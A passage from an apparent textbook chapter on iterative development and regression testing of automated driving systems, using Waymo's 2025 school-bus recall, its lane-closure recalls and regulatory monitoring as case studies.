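The first two terms are the distance lost during the reaction time, while the closing speed rises from *v* to *v + b·t*. The last term is the distance lost while both cars brake and the closing speed falls at the rate *a − b*. When *b* is zero, the formula reduces to the old one. When *b* is 2 m/s², the reference driver needs 24.6 metres instead of 15.8, so a collision in the recorded situation would have counted as avoidable under the old formula. The new formula holds only if the reference driver brakes harder than the other car and the other car is still moving when the gap stops shrinking.

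In the design stage, the other car's braking becomes an eleventh parameter, with a range of perhaps 0 to 3 m/s². The developer also has to extend the range of gaps, which ended at 60 metres. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, with the other car braking at 3 m/s², the reference driver needs a gap of about 62 metres on a dry road and more on a wet one.

In the implementation stage, developers write a new scenario file and change the prediction module to allow for braking. Testers then run the new scenario and repeat some of the old tests.

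The team had to return to the first stage because the scenario was missing from the list, but some failures require going back fewer stages. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find the level to return to when data may be the cause. It separates the requirements for a function, those requirements expressed in terms of data, the specification of the data to generate, and the dataset. If the specification included cars that brake after cutting in but the dataset contains none, the team only has to correct the dataset. If the specification left them out, the team has to revise the specification and everything based on it.

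### Which earlier tests to repeat

To avoid repeating everything, developers keep traceability links from each requirement to the scenario it came from, the modules that fulfil it, the test cases that check it, and the results for each software version. When a module changes, they follow its links to find the affected tests.

In the modular system from the design stage, if the team changes only the prediction module, it has to repeat that module's 10,000 runs and the whole-vehicle tests that depend on prediction. But if the new prediction module needs to know whether the other car's brake lights are on, the sensing module has to report this, and the team may also have to repeat the ten million sensing runs. Two fixes for the same fault can require very different amounts of testing, so it helps to check which modules and tests each fix would affect before choosing one.

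The repeated tests should include scenarios in which the change could make the ADS perform worse. An ADS that predicts other cars will brake may brake hard for harmless cut-ins, and the car behind may hit it. Tests that check only for a collision with the car ahead would not detect this.

Links can only record dependencies that somebody knows about, which is a serious limitation with neural networks. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers. Training it on more examples of braking cars may change numbers that also help it recognize a motorcycle in low sun, although no engineer would have linked the two. The extreme case is called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

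After retraining, a team can repeat a random sample of the old tests to see whether the verdicts have changed. If it repeats 300 and finds no change, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of changed verdicts. In a set of 3 million tests, up to 30,000 verdicts could still have changed. A sample can therefore reveal widespread damage, but it is not enough to show that an earlier claim about very rare failures still holds.

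### The school-bus recall

Hidden dependencies also arise between features that engineers designed separately, as happened at Waymo in 2025. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, while children get on or off. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back.

Waymo's fifth-generation ADS was able to stop for school buses. Waymo had also designed it to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. According to the report that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the ADS then sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus it was waiting for, or another priority vehicle, and drove on. NHTSA's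 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the new software, which most of the fleet receives in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a vehicle slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to install a correction outside its normal release schedule |
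| 5 to 17 November | All affected vehicles receive the correction |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo reports the recall of 3,067 systems to NHTSA |

Waymo's list therefore already included a stopped-school-bus scenario. The gap was in the rules for choosing between two goals, waiting for the bus and not obstructing it. Neurohr and colleagues would call this a consistency problem. The conflict had no visible effect while the old prediction method was in use. The correction gave priority to staying stopped.

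The recall report does not describe Waymo's tests before the August release, so it is unclear whether they included a vehicle waiting at a bus. A link from the prediction method to every feature that used its output would have pointed testers to the feature for priority vehicles. They would still have had to think of the bus as both a reason to wait and a vehicle to make way for.

The recall also shows the limits of testing by distance driven. Waymo knew of 12 police citations that resulted from the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its vehicles were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A test fleet that drove a million miles with the faulty software would have had about a 43% chance of receiving no citations. Not every violation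 leads to a citation, so careful testers might have noticed the fault earlier, but a few hundred varied simulations of a vehicle waiting at a school bus would have tested for it more directly.

### What followed in 2026

The violations continued after the correction. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 in the months before December 2025, including five after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem.

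Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. A Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this as preliminary information, and investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

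Correcting the software's priorities could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. To cover this case, the developer would need a functional scenario that includes the remote assistant, and a requirement that states when the vehicle may act on the assistant's answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses, among other things, in the first question of its letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

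Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall. On this evidence, matching human drivers would be a low standard for school buses, and the legal duty to wait is a better acceptance criterion.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened in the winter.

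Waymo had a similar experience with closed motorway lanes. In April 2026, six of its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on one day in May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted motorway driving, changed the software, and began resuming service on 25 June.

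*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo then withdrew from motorways again and recalled all 4,488 vehicles while it worked on a lasting solution. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

The recurrence suggests that the tests of the June correction did not cover enough of the variety of closed lanes. Published scenario generation methods also covered temporary changes to the road less than any other part of the scene. When a team adds a scenario after an incident, it should therefore look for the whole class to which the incident belongs, because a file that reproduces one row of cones in San Francisco tests little else.

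### Development processes with a way back

Ullrich and colleagues compare three existing processes and propose their own. The first comes from VVM, a German research project that continued the work of PEGASUS. Developers start with a structured description of the ODD and use it for both design and testing. They build the safety argument alongside the system, so they know where each test fits in the argument. Of the four processes, this one is closest to a waterfall, and Ullrich and colleagues do not credit it with monitoring in service or repeated refinement of the product.

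Waymo repeats its safety assessment throughout the life of the product. Before deployment, it uses simulation and test drives to predict whether the system will meet the acceptance criteria. After deployment, it compares the prediction with actual performance and revises both the product and the assessment process. The school-bus fault is an example of this process, since Waymo detected the first event through its own monitoring. The fault also shows that the process depends on the quality of the correction.

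Tesla's loop, which the company calls a data engine, centres on training data. Engineers train a network and run it in customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions but does not control the car. More than 200 automatic triggers detect likely errors and collect recordings. Software labels the recordings, and engineers add them to the training data and tests, retrain the network and repeat the process.

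Shadow mode could collect thousands of real cut-ins without putting anyone at extra risk. But like a replayed recording, it cannot show how most of them would have ended if the software had been driving. Ullrich and colleagues also note that Tesla gives no information about the safety argument for moving software from shadow mode to driving the car.

Their own proposal, the iterative data-based V-model, combines features of all three. Developers derive specifications for the system and its data from the ODD, then build the system using simulated data. They evaluate it five times: on simulated data, on recorded real data, in shadow mode, in closed-loop tests such as those on a proving ground, and in road trials. If monitoring after release reveals a deficiency, they return to the ODD and begin another cycle.

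| Process | What it keeps of the waterfall | What sends developers back |
|---|---|---|
| VVM | The order of specification, implementation and testing, with a safety argument throughout | No built-in return from service |
| Waymo | Development followed by assessment in each cycle | Differences between predicted and actual safety |
| Tesla | Training, then tests, then release | Recordings that suggest an error by the network |
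| Iterative data-based V-model | A complete V in each cycle, with specifications before construction | Any deficiency found in an evaluation or in service |

Ullrich and colleagues rate the processes on 18 criteria, and their proposal fails outright on only one, safety assessment, which they deliberately leave to the developer. This is little evidence of how well the process works, because they derived the criteria from their own analysis. They illustrate the process with a motorway system but do not build one. The comparison dates from 2024 and relies on what the companies had published. The proposal's most useful contribution is its rules for deciding how far back to go after a failure.

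### For and against keeping the stages

One argument for developing in stages is that it makes changes traceable. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe every relevant design change since March 2020, including the date, the reason, the software versions before and after, and the vehicles that received it. It also asked for every related test and the criteria used to judge it. A company that finishes and records each stage can answer such questions, but a company that changes requirements, data and software at the same time may be unable to reconstruct why the vehicle behaved as it did.

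Independent reviewers also need a finished version of the software, because if it changes while they assess it, their conclusions may not apply to the new version.

Fixed criteria make it harder for a team to loosen a test so that its system passes. If an ADS fails because it reacts a tenth of a second later than the reference driver, the team could turn the failure into a pass by adding a tenth of a second to the reference driver's reaction time. If the criterion comes from a completed stage, the team has to reopen that stage and justify the change.

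The main argument against stages is that faulty software may stay on the road while a team revises requirements and repeats tests. After Waymo decided to correct the school-bus fault, it took 18 days to update every vehicle, and the last of the 12 citations dates from that period. Going through every stage would probably have taken longer. Stages also fit poorly with learned components, whose training data grows every day.

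A developer can reduce this conflict by narrowing the ODD first and correcting the software afterwards. Waymo did this with motorways. It also changed its operations on 20 April 2026, the day an unoccupied vehicle encountered a flooded road it could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Restricting the ODD protects people while the team works through the stages, but it reduces service. It seems best to keep each stage's recorded output and the checks between stages, and to drop only the assumption that a project goes through the stages once.

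### Approval as an experiment

Monitoring vehicles after release gives regulators information about rare events that no approval test can provide. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it knew of a single incident, in Atlanta. It reasoned that with two million miles of driving a week, similar incidents had probably already happened, and it set out to find them. Monitoring also led California to bar Waymo from the state's motorways in November 2026, because its vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which the state's motor vehicle department called "an imminent hazard to public safety".

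Regulators would miss some dangerous faults if they relied on crash reports alone. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck and injured a child near a school, and a report under NHTSA's standing order on crashes prompted an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The school-bus investigation began with a media report, because the fault had put children at risk for weeks without causing a crash.

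Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, takes a more critical view of monitoring in Europe. He starts from the premise that nobody can fully inspect or verify an ADS in a laboratory, partly because some of its behaviour emerges only from interactions in open surroundings. In response, the EU regulation of 2022 limits driving to an ODD, bases assessment on the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and relies on road tests and surveillance after approval. Eriksson argues that this last measure removes the boundary between testing and deployment, with uncertainty still unresolved at approval and the public made subjects in an endless experiment.

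The statistics support much of this description, since some evidence about very rare failures can come only from driving in traffic. The children in Austin had no more choice in this than other road users, and they had less to gain than the passengers.

Monitoring does not create the uncertainty, and without monitoring the same risks would continue with less chance of discovery. Eriksson's criticism is strongest when applied to the terms of the experiment, such as who sees the results and which results would end it. A regulator could set those terms before approval, for example by stating how many entries into closed lanes would trigger a suspension of motorway driving.

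Europe may also find it hard to combine the results. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, complains of fragmented national oversight and limited data sharing. If a dangerous kind of cut-in happened once in each of ten countries, each country's authority might treat it as an isolated event. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* calls for an EU agency to collect data on assisted and automated driving, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings.
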